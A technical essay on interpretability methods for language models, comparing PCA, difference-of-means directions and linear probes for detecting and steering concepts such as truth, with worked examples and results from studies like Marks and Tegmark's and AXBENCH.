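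More data removes only the errors due to chance. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) notes that the threshold disappears when n grows much faster than d. But if the activations vary more with topic than with truth, a larger sample just gives a more accurate estimate of the topic direction.

The assumption of equal noise is also far from accurate for language models. If all directions had about the same variance, two out of 4,096 would account for well under 1% of the total, but *Truth is Universal* reports about 10% for the first two components of LLaMA3-8B's activations. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that the threshold depends on how the noise is distributed, so the figures above indicate the rough size of the problem and can't replace a test on the actual activations.

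### Raising the concept's share of the variance

The simplest way to reduce nuisance variation is to write the inputs in a fixed template, as Marks and Tegmark did. A template can also strengthen the concept's effect on the activations. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) placed each input in a prompt that asks the model to consider the amount of some concept, such as truthfulness. They usually read the activation at the prompt's last token, just before the model states the amount. In a task of choosing the more pleasant of two situations, the token for "happiness" in the prompt also worked well, but mainly in the middle layers, while the last token worked in the middle and later layers.

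When the data cover several topics, a second method is to centre each topic separately by subtracting its own average. This removes the term that differences between the topic averages add to the covariance matrix. The difference between true and false statements remains if every topic contains both. If all the statements about cities were true and all those about animals were false, centring by topic would remove the difference between true and false statements along with the difference between topics.

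*Truth is Universal* combined this method with averaging. The researchers centred twelve datasets of affirmative and negated statements on six topics. They then replaced the activations in each dataset with two averages, one for its true statements and one for its false statements. The share of variance captured by the first two components rose from about 10% to over 60%.

Part of that rise follows from the procedure. Averaging over many statements removes most of the variation within each class. After centring, the two averages in each dataset are also equal and opposite, so the 24 points can have at most twelve principal components. If the variance were spread evenly across twelve components, two of them would explain 17%. The observed 60% is much higher, which is good evidence that the truth differences on different topics point in similar directions. But the averaging step uses the labels,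 so the result doesn't show that PCA could have found these directions without labels.

Labels are often used to choose the layer as well. The same researchers compared the variance between true and false statements with the variance within each class at every layer, and chose layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B because the ratio was highest there. In one of their tests, Zou and colleagues used 25 labelled examples to choose the layer and to decide which end of the component represented "true". PCA can't determine which end represents "true", because the data have the same variance along a component and its negative. Choosing among a few dozen layers uses far less information from the labels than fitting 4,096 weights, but a plot of the best layer will separate the classes somewhat better than a plot of a layer chosen in advance.

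### Contrast pairs and the effect of centring

A contrast pair is two inputs that differ only in the concept, such as the same question with a right and a wrong answer. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels what they have in common, including the topic. This leaves δ or −δ, depending on the order of subtraction, plus the combined noise of both activations, which has a variance of 2σ² in every direction.

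Suppose half of the differences contain δ and half contain −δ. Their variance along δ, beyond the noise, is then |δ|². The ratio of concept variance to noise variance is |δ|²/(2σ²), twice what it was for single activations. Although there are half as many points, the threshold for |δ| still falls. For 1,000 activations in 500 pairs, it falls from about 2.8σ to 2.4σ, even if there was no topic variation to cancel.

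The assumption about signs is essential. If the researcher always subtracts the false member of the pair from the true one, every difference is δ plus noise, and the average difference is δ. PCA begins by subtracting the average, which removes δ, so the first component shows whatever else varies most between the pairs.

Four differences in two dimensions are enough to see the problem:

(5, 1), (5, −1), (5, 2), (5, −2)

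They all point mainly along the first axis. Their average is (5, 0), and after centring they become (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 2) and (0, −2). The first component is the second axis, perpendicular to the direction that the researcher wanted. If the researcher first reverses the sign of every second difference, the list becomes

(5, 1), (−5, 1), (5, 2), (−5, 2)

The average is now (0, 1.5), and the first component is the first axis, as intended. Leaving out the centring step would also work here, as would averaging the original differences, which gives the difference of means. When the researcher knows which member of each pair is true, averaging is usually better, because reversing signs and running PCA means discarding that knowledge and then trying to recover it.

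In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) deliberately used centring to delete a direction. They wanted to find out, without labels, which answers to yes–no questions a model represents as true. For each question, they formed one input with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". The two activations differ because the inputs contain different answer words and because only one of the answers is right.

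The difference between the words "Yes" and "No" points the same way in every pair, but the truth difference changes sign from question to question, because the right answer is sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No". Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No". This removed the constant effect of the words but kept the truth difference. They then computed the first principal component of the differences within the pairs.

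The method depends on each of the two answers being right about equally often, which the researchers ensured in their datasets. If "Yes" were right for 90% of the questions, centring would leave only 36% of the truth variance, and if "Yes" were always right, it would leave none.

They tested this on ten datasets and six language models, but left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. The sign of the first component alone identified the right answer in 70.1% of cases. Their main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe to give confident probabilities that add up to 1 for the two answers, reached 71.2%. The models' own outputs, adjusted so that both answers came up equally often, were right in 67.2% of cases, and logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. For the first component and CCS, which don't use labels, the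 researchers counted whichever assignment of "true" and "false" to the two sides was more accurate.

The component was therefore related to truth, but it was well short of the best available direction. For T0, the first component reached 65.3% accuracy, while logistic regression reached 90.5% on the same activations. A search for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, whatever their overall variance, reached 79.0%. Burns and colleagues tried this alternative because a large variance doesn't prove that a direction is important to the model. Stretching a direction in activation space and adjusting the later layers to compensate changes its variance without changing the model's behaviour.

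*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes another weakness. Removing the words "Yes" and "No" deletes the most prominent difference within the pairs, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. For example, if half of the questions also contained someone's opinion about the answer, agreement with that opinion could vary more than truth and determine the first component.

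Zou and colleagues handled the signs of the differences in two ways. For what they call functions, such as honesty, they ran the same text with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to be dishonest. The differences all point from dishonest to honest, so ordinary PCA would remove their common direction. To keep it, the researchers multiplied every second difference by −1, as in the example above. For concepts such as truthfulness, they usually paired inputs at random, so the signs were already mixed. In both cases, they used the first principal component of the differences as the direction of the concept or function.

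With enough data, random pairing gives the same principal components as ordinary PCA, because the difference between two independent activations has exactly twice the covariance of a single activation. Zou and colleagues also scaled each difference to the same length, which can change the result somewhat. Subtraction removes variation only when the paired inputs have something in common beyond the template. This fits Zou and colleagues' observation that pairing helps when the two inputs are similar in everything except the concept.

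*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, presents PCA on difference vectors as a basic technique of the field, using a formula without alternating signs. This works for random pairs, but a researcher who applies it to pairs in a fixed order, with software that centres the data automatically, will lose the direction.

Zou and colleagues typically used between 5 and 128 pairs, very few for thousands of dimensions. For pairs with opposite labels and equal noise in each of 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is about 3.4σ with 128 pairs and 4σ with 64. Their directions often predicted the concept well, so either the classes must have been far apart or the noise was concentrated in far fewer than 4,096 directions. The second is plausible because the variance of real activations is distributed very unevenly across directions.

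Small samples still caused some failures. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of runs did much worse than average because the examples happened to share superficial features that the first component captured. They repeated the procedure 15 times for LLaMA-2-Chat-13B on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, using different examples from the same source each time. Accuracy averaged 49.6%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points.

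## Why the steering vector, the probe and the principal component differ

A researcher can compute the difference of means, a linear probe and the first principal component from the same labelled activations, but the three usually point in different directions because each is the solution to a different problem. Researchers still often fit one for one purpose and reuse it for another, for instance by steering with a probe's weights.

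### Three directions from the same activations

The difference of means, δ, takes no account of how the activations vary within each class.

The first principal component is the top eigenvector of the total covariance. For two classes of equal size, this covariance is Σ = W + δδᵀ/4, where W is the within-class covariance and δ is the difference between the class means.

A probe needs a score that separates the classes, so it needs a large gap between the class averages relative to the spread within each class. Fisher's linear discriminant, which dates from 1936, is the direction w that maximizes this ratio, (w·δ)²/(wᵀWw). The solution is

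w = W⁻¹δ

Many papers write the probe direction as Σ⁻¹δ, using Σ for the within-class covariance W. Multiplying δ by W⁻¹ divides its component along each principal axis of W by the variance along that axis. The probe therefore gives more weight to directions in which activations within a class vary little.

Marks and Tegmark proved that logistic regression finds the same direction if the data are unlimited and both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance. On real data, the two directions can differ. For example, if a hyperplane separates the training examples perfectly, logistic regression tends towards the boundary with the widest margin.

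Two numbers per activation are enough to pull the three directions apart. Suppose the true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so that δ = (2, 0), and let

W = [[1, 1.6], [1.6, 4]]

Within each class, the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4, and their correlation is 0.8. The last column of the table assumes bell curves and a threshold halfway between the class averages.

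| Direction | Angle | Gap between class averages | Standard deviation within a class | Gap in standard deviations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0° | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 84% |
| Probe | −22° | 1.86 | 0.56 | 3.3 | 95% |
| First principal component | 61° | 0.97 | 2.16 | 0.45 | 59% |

The probe's weights are proportional to (1, −0.4), so its score is x₁ − 0.4x₂. x₂ has the same average in both classes and by itself gives no information about truth. But within each class, x₁ is on average 0.4 higher when x₂ is 1 higher. Subtracting 0.4x₂ removes this shared variation without changing the gap of 2 between the class averages.

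The first number in the activation (0.8, 3) is closer to the average for the true class than to the average for the false class, so a classifier based on the difference of means labels the activation true. But the second number is unusually high, which accounts for about 1.2 of the first. The probe's score is therefore 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so it labels the activation false, the more likely label.

The first principal component mostly follows the variation that the classes share. Within each class, the activations vary most along a line at 67 degrees, and the difference between the classes rotates the component only slightly, to 61 degrees. The variance along the component is 4.9, compared with 2.0 along δ and 1.2 along the probe. The probe is almost perpendicular to the 67-degree line, so the shared variation has little effect on its output.

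### When the directions coincide

If the two numbers in the example were uncorrelated within each class, the probe would have no shared noise to cancel and would point along δ, at 0 degrees. The first principal component would point at 90 degrees, because the second number would still vary more than the first. If the within-class variances were also equal, all three directions would coincide.

The probe is parallel to the difference of means, δ, exactly when δ is a principal axis of W. The first principal component is parallel to both only if the variance along δ, including the part due to the class difference, is also larger than along any other direction.

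The component can't coincide with only one of the other two. Multiplying the probe's weights by the total covariance gives

Σw = (W + δδᵀ/4)W⁻¹δ = (1 + δᵀW⁻¹δ/4)δ

which is a multiple of δ. If w were a principal component, Σw would also be a multiple of w, so w and δ would be parallel. If δ is a principal component, then Σδ is a multiple of δ, and so is Wδ, which again makes the probe parallel to δ.

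But this holds only for exact agreement. Suppose δ = (4, 0) and W = [[1, 0.09], [0.09, 0.01]], so that the second number has a standard deviation of only 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the first. The first principal component is then about 1 degree from δ, and a plot would show two well-separated clouds along it. But the probe is at −84 degrees. It uses the second number, which hardly varies, to separate the classes by 9.2 standard deviations, compared with 4 along δ. So a reader can't infer the probe's direction from a component that lines up almost perfectly with the difference of means.

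### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers faced the same problem before language model researchers did. They train classifiers on recordings from many sensors and want to know which sensors pick up the activity they are studying. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned against using the classifier's weights to answer this. They distinguished between filters and patterns. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, while a pattern shows how strongly and with what sign the signal appears in each sensor.

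Their simplest example has two sensors. One records the signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and the other records only the disturbance, x₂ = d. The filter (1, −1) recovers the signal, since x₁ − x₂ = s. The pattern is (1, 0), because a change in the signal changes only the first sensor. Someone who mistook the filter for the pattern would conclude that the signal is equally strong in both sensors.

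A sensor without any signal can receive the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the classes differ only in the first sensor, but the optimal filter is proportional to (1, 2), so the second sensor gets twice the weight of the first. They also imagined a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut and removed the wrong tissue.

A filter and its pattern are related by a simple formula. For a single filter w, the pattern is proportional to Σw, the covariance between each sensor and the filter's output. In the worked example above, Σ is [[2, 1.6], [1.6, 4]] and w is proportional to (5, −2), so the pattern is proportional to

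(2 × 5 − 1.6 × 2, 1.6 × 5 − 4 × 2) = (6.8, 0)

This is the direction of δ, which follows from the formula for Σw in the previous subsection. The difference of means is therefore the pattern that corresponds to Fisher's discriminant, the filter for the class difference. Brain researchers still convert filters to patterns. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converts decoder weights this way before comparing brain regions.

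Patterns also tend to be more stable than filters. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each probe five times, holding out a different part of the data each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between their weight vectors was 0.82 (about 35 degrees) for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.84 (about 33 degrees) for Qwen 2.5 7B. The median was 0.99 (8 degrees) for both the pattern and the difference of means.

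### Why a probe's weights are a doubtful steering vector

Steering changes the activations, while a probe's weights are a filter for reading a concept from them. In the two-sensor example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are two numbers in a network's activation, s is a concept and d is the length of the sentence. When the concept becomes stronger in ordinary text, the activation moves along (1, 0). Adding the probe's weights, (1, −1), raises x₁ but also lowers x₂. If a later layer uses x₂ to estimate sentence length, this changes that estimate as well as the concept.

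Adding the difference of means to the activations reproduces the average change that accompanies the concept in the data. That change includes everything else that differs on average between the two sets of examples, so the vector doesn't isolate the concept.

The argument doesn't prove that the difference of means always steers better. To a first approximation, adding a small vector v changes some feature of the output by r·v, where r depends on how the later layers use the activation. For a vector of fixed length, the change is largest when v is parallel to r. If the later layers cancel noise the same way the probe does, r is parallel to the probe's weights, and steering along them has the larger effect. But a probe is fitted to the researcher's labels without information about the later layers, so the only way to find out which direction steers better is to intervene on the activations.

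### Probes on directions that the network doesn't use

Dividing by the variance causes more trouble when some directions have almost no variance. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) analyses probes that predict a number instead of a class. The unregularized version, ordinary least squares, minimizes the squared error over n activations. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to keep the weights small.

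Coordinates along different principal components are uncorrelated, so the fitting problem splits into a separate one for each component. The weight on component i is

wᵢ = cᵢ / (σᵢ² + λ/n)

where σᵢ² is the variance along the component and cᵢ is the covariance between the activations' coordinates on it and the target.

In a finite sample, even a component unrelated to the target has some covariance with it by chance. This covariance is typically about σᵢσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target. Without the penalty, the resulting weight is about σ_f/(σᵢ√n), which grows without limit as the component's variance shrinks.

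For example, suppose there are 8,000 activations and the target has a standard deviation of 1. A component with a standard deviation of 2 and a real correlation of 0.5 with the target has a covariance of 1 with it. Dividing by the component's variance, 4, gives a weight of 0.25. An unrelated component with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a covariance of about 0.00011 by chance. Dividing by its variance, 0.0001, gives a weight of about 1.1, more than four times as large. With λ = 10,000, the first weight falls only to 0.19, but the second falls to about 0.0001.

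The formula also covers the two-class probe, because the covariance between the activations and a class label is proportional to δ. With λ = 0, least squares gives Fisher's direction. As λ grows, the probe turns towards the difference of means. It doesn't turn towards the first principal component, since a component with high variance but no covariance with the target gets no weight at any λ.

Emneby and colleagues tested the theory on two networks for which they knew the correct result of each intervention. In both, they compared the unregularized probe with ridge probes at various values of λ and kept the ridge probe whose interventions worked best. As a reference, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction step by step until interventions along it have the right effect on the output, regardless of how well the direction predicts the target.

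The first network was a toy transformer with four layers and 64 dimensions, trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each state. These three probabilities define a point in a triangle, which the probes estimate from the activations. The researchers used every sequence of one to eight tokens, so sampling could not introduce chance covariance. To intervene, they shifted the activation until the probe's estimate matched a new set of probabilities, then compared the network's next-token prediction with the one those probabilities imply.

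The second was Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023. The probes predicted a person's year of birth from the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name, using 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". For the intervention, the researchers replaced one person's coordinate along the direction with a second person's. If the model uses the direction, the decade it predicts for the first person should change to the second person's.

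Both errors in the table are mean squared errors. The toy network's probes span a plane, so each angle listed for it is the larger of the two angles between planes.

| Network | Direction | Prediction error | Intervention error | Variance | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Unregularized probe | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 1.16 × 10⁻⁸ | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
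| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unregularized probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

In both networks, the unregularized probe predicted best on the data used to fit it, but intervening along it had almost no effect. In Llama-2-7B, it left an error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probes predicted less well, but intervening along them had almost the same effect as DAS, even though they were trained only to predict.

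In the toy network, a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ carried 91.5% of the unregularized probe's squared weight. In Llama-2-7B, the weight was spread over many components, so the researchers also tested whether a combination of them affected the model's output. They ran DAS within the span of the 100 components with the largest weights and found no direction that did.

A test on held-out data would have exposed only one of the two bad probes. In Llama-2-7B, the unregularized probe's error rose from 0.05 on the training data to 0.38 on held-out prompts, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. In the toy network, the unregularized probe predicted about ten times better than the ridge probe even on held-out sequences, but steering with it had no effect. The low-variance directions in that network carry information about the target that the network doesn't use, so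 the probe could predict well on new data without being a good steering vector.

Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by the effect of interventions. They note that even the best ridge probes left a substantial intervention error in Llama-2-7B, the only language model they tested, and that their theory covers probes that predict numbers, whereas most probes in practice use logistic regression. The theory explains why an unregularized probe can go wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that ridge regression finds the directions the network uses, or that those directions have high variance.

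### An accurate probe can be almost invisible in a PCA plot

A direction with little variance can only have a short arrow in a plot of the first two principal components. The variance along a unit direction is the sum of its squared coordinates on all the components, each multiplied by that component's variance. If V₂ is the variance of the second component, the first two coordinates alone contribute at least V₂ times the squared visible length. Therefore

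visible length ≤ √(variance along the direction / V₂)

The same argument, with the variance of the first component in place of V₂, limits the direction's coordinate on the first axis. That variance was 25,570 in Llama-2-7B, so the unregularized probe's coordinate is at most √(0.021/25,570), or about 0.0009. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a coordinate of about 0.016.

The directions that did change the output are hardly easier to see, with a limit of 0.012 for the ridge probe and 0.018 for DAS. In a PCA plot, these activations would vary thousands of times more along the first axis than along either direction, and the direction the model uses for years of birth would be almost perpendicular to that axis.

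A probe may still be accurate if its arrow is too short to see in a PCA plot, and the network may or may not use its direction. A long arrow means the probe reads a direction with high variance, at least compared with the second component. That rules out the failure that Emneby and colleagues describe, but it doesn't show that steering will work.

### How the three directions compare at detecting and steering

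The largest direct comparison so far is *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It covers 500 concepts at each of two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models from 2024. Each concept had 144 short training texts, half of which expressed it.

They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, they added each direction to the activations while the model answered ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low. They chose the steering strength separately for each method and concept, so no direction scored worse just because its vector was too short.

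| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| First component of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Detection accuracy was a poor predictor of steering performance. The probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high at steering. The probe steered no better than the first principal component, which was far worse at detecting concepts.

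Wu and colleagues computed the first principal component from only the texts with the concept, so the difference between the classes couldn't contribute to its variance. That doesn't seem to explain the low scores, because the scores didn't differ significantly when the researchers used all the texts. Zou and colleagues' method with random pairs also used texts with and without the concept, and it did only a little better.

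None of the three directions steered well in absolute terms, whereas asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. ReFT-r1, a method the researchers introduced, trains one direction for both detection and steering. It scored 0.938 at detection and 0.543 at steering, so one direction can evidently do both when trained for both.

A comparison of only two directions can't show whether something between them would do better. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore tested a whole family,

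w_λ ∝ (W + λI)⁻¹δ

where I is the identity matrix, so that λ is added to the variance in every direction. This is the path that ridge regression follows from Fisher's discriminant to the difference of means. In the two-dimensional example, λ = 1 turns the probe from −22 to −18 degrees, and λ = 10 turns it to about −7.

The experiments used LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and two concepts, the truth of answers to questions and the sentiment of reviews. Adding a longer or more disruptive vector can look like better steering, so the experiments compared all directions at the same level of side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences.

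Detection worked best when λ was close to the average within-class variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 when the difference of means was used as the probe direction. Steering worked best when λ was between 10 and 316 times that variance, which gives directions much closer to the difference of means. In repeat tests at ten depths in each model, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe direction in 59 of 60 cases.

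This matters more for some concepts than for others. For truth, the direction that was best or nearly best at detecting it had only 21 to 64% as much steering effect as the difference of means. Similarly, in Marks and Tegmark's interventions, the difference of means usually changed the models' verdicts more than logistic regression did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction had 27 to 56% more effect. That advantage shrank or disappeared when detection and steering used matching texts.

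The gap in detection between the two ends of the family is much larger in Sadeghi and Becker's results than in *AXBENCH*. One plausible reason is that *AXBENCH* had 144 texts per concept, from which a probe can learn little about which noise to cancel, whereas Sadeghi and Becker had thousands of examples. They also read the activation at the last token, while Wu and colleagues combined scores from all tokens in a text.

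Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from a formula, so their results may not hold exactly for probes trained by logistic regression. They also controlled for the side effect only on unrelated text, where two directions can look equally disruptive even if one does more damage on the task itself.

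## The plots of true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark compared steering directions as part of a larger study of LLaMA-2 models, which combined plots, probes and interventions on the same activations. Other researchers have since repeated and extended parts of the study with newer models. No other plots in this literature have had such thorough follow-up, so they are a good example of what a plot can reveal and where it misleads.

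### Statements built for plotting

Marks and Tegmark used fixed templates and also controlled the words that filled them. For the statements about cities, they drew each false country in proportion to how often it appears in the true statements, so a statement that ends in "China" is no more likely to be false than any other. For comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", they used only numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, because the size of the numbers dominated the first components when the range was wider.

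They also joined statements about cities with "and", as in "It is the case both that … and that …". The two parts are true independently of each other, each with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so the whole statement is true half the time. As a harder test, they added three collections that other researchers had compiled less carefully. For example, one labels the statement "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" as true.

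The swapping experiment with Chicago and Toronto determined which token and layer to plot. In LLaMA-2-13B, layer 15 was the last layer at which swapping the activation at the end of the statement had a large effect, so the plots use layer 15 activations at the closing punctuation mark. Other middle layers gave similar plots. Each input contained only the statement, with no request to judge it, so the plots can't simply show the model preparing to output TRUE or FALSE.

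Whether statements end in a full stop affects how well a direction separates the true ones from the false ones. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured this effect with pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." When both sentences end in a full stop, their last tokens are identical, so no direction can tell them apart before the first layer, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, the AUROC at that point averaged 0.534 across six small models. A full probe beat the best single direction from the pairs by an average of 0.094 with the full stop but only 0.016 without it, so leaving it out also made truth look simpler than it is.

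### What the first plots showed

In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements separated in plots of the first two principal components for each templated dataset. The separation appeared within a few layers in the first half of the network, and somewhat later for compound statements.

Marks and Tegmark then projected other datasets onto the same two components they had computed from the city statements. The first component also separated true from false statements in many of these datasets, including the ones they hadn't written themselves. This is stronger evidence than a separation within one dataset, because the new statements weren't used to compute the components.

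The plots for number comparisons varied with model size. In LLaMA-2-7B, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements plotted together clustered by surface features, such as whether the statement contained the token "eighty". In LLaMA-2-13B, each kind of comparison separated by truth, but in opposite directions, so the true "larger than" statements lay on the same side as the false "smaller than" statements. In LLaMA-2-70B, both kinds separated by truth in the same direction.

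Negation produced a third arrangement. At layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separated along one axis, while their negations, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", separated along a roughly perpendicular axis. The two axes pointed in opposite directions in earlier layers and in the same direction in later layers.

### Two features behind the misaligned axes

Marks and Tegmark proposed that the model represents two features that correlate with truth in these data. One tracks truth in every dataset, while the other's correlation with truth reverses when the statements are negated. They suggested that the second feature may be close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both "Beijing is in China", which is true, and "Beijing is not in China", which is false.

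The idea fits in one line. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Then

x = m + t·a + t·p·b + e

where m is the average activation of the dataset, a is the direction that tracks truth, b is the direction that reverses, and e is everything else. Among affirmative statements, the difference of means between true and false is 2(a + b). Among negated ones, it is 2(a − b). The dot product of these two differences is

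4(a + b)·(a − b) = 4(|a|² − |b|²)

The two axes in the plot are perpendicular if a and b have the same length, whatever the angle between a and b. If a is longer, the angle between the axes is acute. If b is longer, it is obtuse and approaches 180 degrees as b grows relative to a. The plots change across layers as one would expect if the model first represented association and then gradually gave more weight to truth.

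The formula also explains why a probe can fail on negated statements. A probe trained only on affirmative statements, with weights along a + b, gives true and false negated statements the same average score when a and b are equally long. When b is longer, the probe classifies true negated statements as false. Training on a balanced mixture of affirmative and negated statements solves this, because the b terms cancel in the class averages and the difference of means becomes 2a.

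Marks and Tegmark tested this remedy by adding the negated statements about cities to the training data, and the probes generalised better. Most of the improvement was on negated statements about Spanish words. Adding "smaller than" comparisons to "larger than" ones also helped, though neither kind of comparison resembles the other test statements. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both kinds classified over 95% of the translations correctly with all three fitting methods. Transfer was generally weaker in the 7B model, which is consistent with its plots.

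### True text and probable text

Language models are trained to predict text, so the plots might instead show how probable each statement is. Truth and probability are hard to tell apart for the affirmative statements, where the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it is 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations.

When a statement is negated, the more probable version tends to be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country. The correlation between truth and probability falls to −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations, so a direction that correctly classifies both affirmative and negated statements can't be measuring probability alone.

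As a further control, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset of 10,000 texts that make no factual claim. LLaMA-13B generated the texts, each ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained to distinguish these two endings did well on affirmative translations but worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated.

The control doesn't distinguish truth from every related property. All the statements are simple and uncontroversial, so the same direction might represent whether a statement is commonly believed or easy to verify, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge.

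### Interventions on the truth direction

Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model uses these directions by taking vectors from one dataset and applying them to another. The prompt gave two Spanish translations with correct verdicts, then a third translation for the model to judge. They added the vector at the end of the third statement if it was false and subtracted it if it was true.

They measured the effect as a share of the model's normal gap between true and false statements. Suppose the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, a gap of 1.2. If the vector raises the average for false statements to 0.3, an increase of 0.9, the effect is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. A value of 1 means the vector raises the average for false statements to the normal average for true ones.

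| Source of the vector | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
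| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

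A vector computed from sentences about cities can make LLaMA-2-13B misjudge Spanish vocabulary. This is good evidence that the model uses something general along this direction, which neither the plots nor the probes could show.

The difference of means had an advantage in the 13B model partly because of the scaling. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement raised the corresponding probe's score to that of the average true statement. This leaves the difference-of-means vector δ unchanged. The logistic regression vector gets a length of |δ| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the probe's weights and δ, so at 60 degrees it would be half as long as δ. Direction probably matters too, since Sadeghi and Becker found a similar advantage for truth when they compared vectors with equal side effects. In the 70B model, the two methods gave similar results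 except when the vector came from likely and unlikely text.

That control vector, the difference of means from texts without factual content, still had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark suspect that the cause is the correlation of 0.95 between truth and probability among the translations, but they list the result as an open question. If they are right, the test can't distinguish a vector for truth from one for probability, because both should push the verdict the same way. Negated translations would be a better test. Their correlation is −0.89, so a vector for probability should push the verdict the wrong way.

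Adding "smaller than" statements to the number comparisons made the probes more accurate on translations, but in the 13B model it reduced the vector's effect for false statements from 0.71 to 0.26. The two-feature account predicts the gain in accuracy but does not explain the weaker effect.

### From one truth direction to a plane

*Truth is Universal* turned the two-feature idea into a method. The study's six topics included chemical symbols, animal classes and the home countries of inventors. It uses the formula above for an activation, and calls a the "general truth direction" and b the "polarity-sensitive truth direction". Polarity is the grammatical term for whether a statement is affirmative or negated. The researchers estimated both directions by least squares. With balanced data, a is a quarter of the sum of the affirmative and negated differences of means, and b is a quarter of the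 result of subtracting the negated difference from the affirmative one.

In LLaMA3-8B, the general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction scored close to 1 on affirmative statements from topics held out of the fit, and close to 0 on negated ones, where it almost always ranked false statements above true ones.

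PCA on the centred and averaged activations gave almost the same plane. One component captured about 60% of the variance for affirmative statements alone, but it took two to exceed 60% when negated statements were added. The first of these two components had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the general direction, and the second had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the polarity-sensitive direction. Each axis of the plot therefore closely matched one of the two features, though in principle it could have been any mixture of them.

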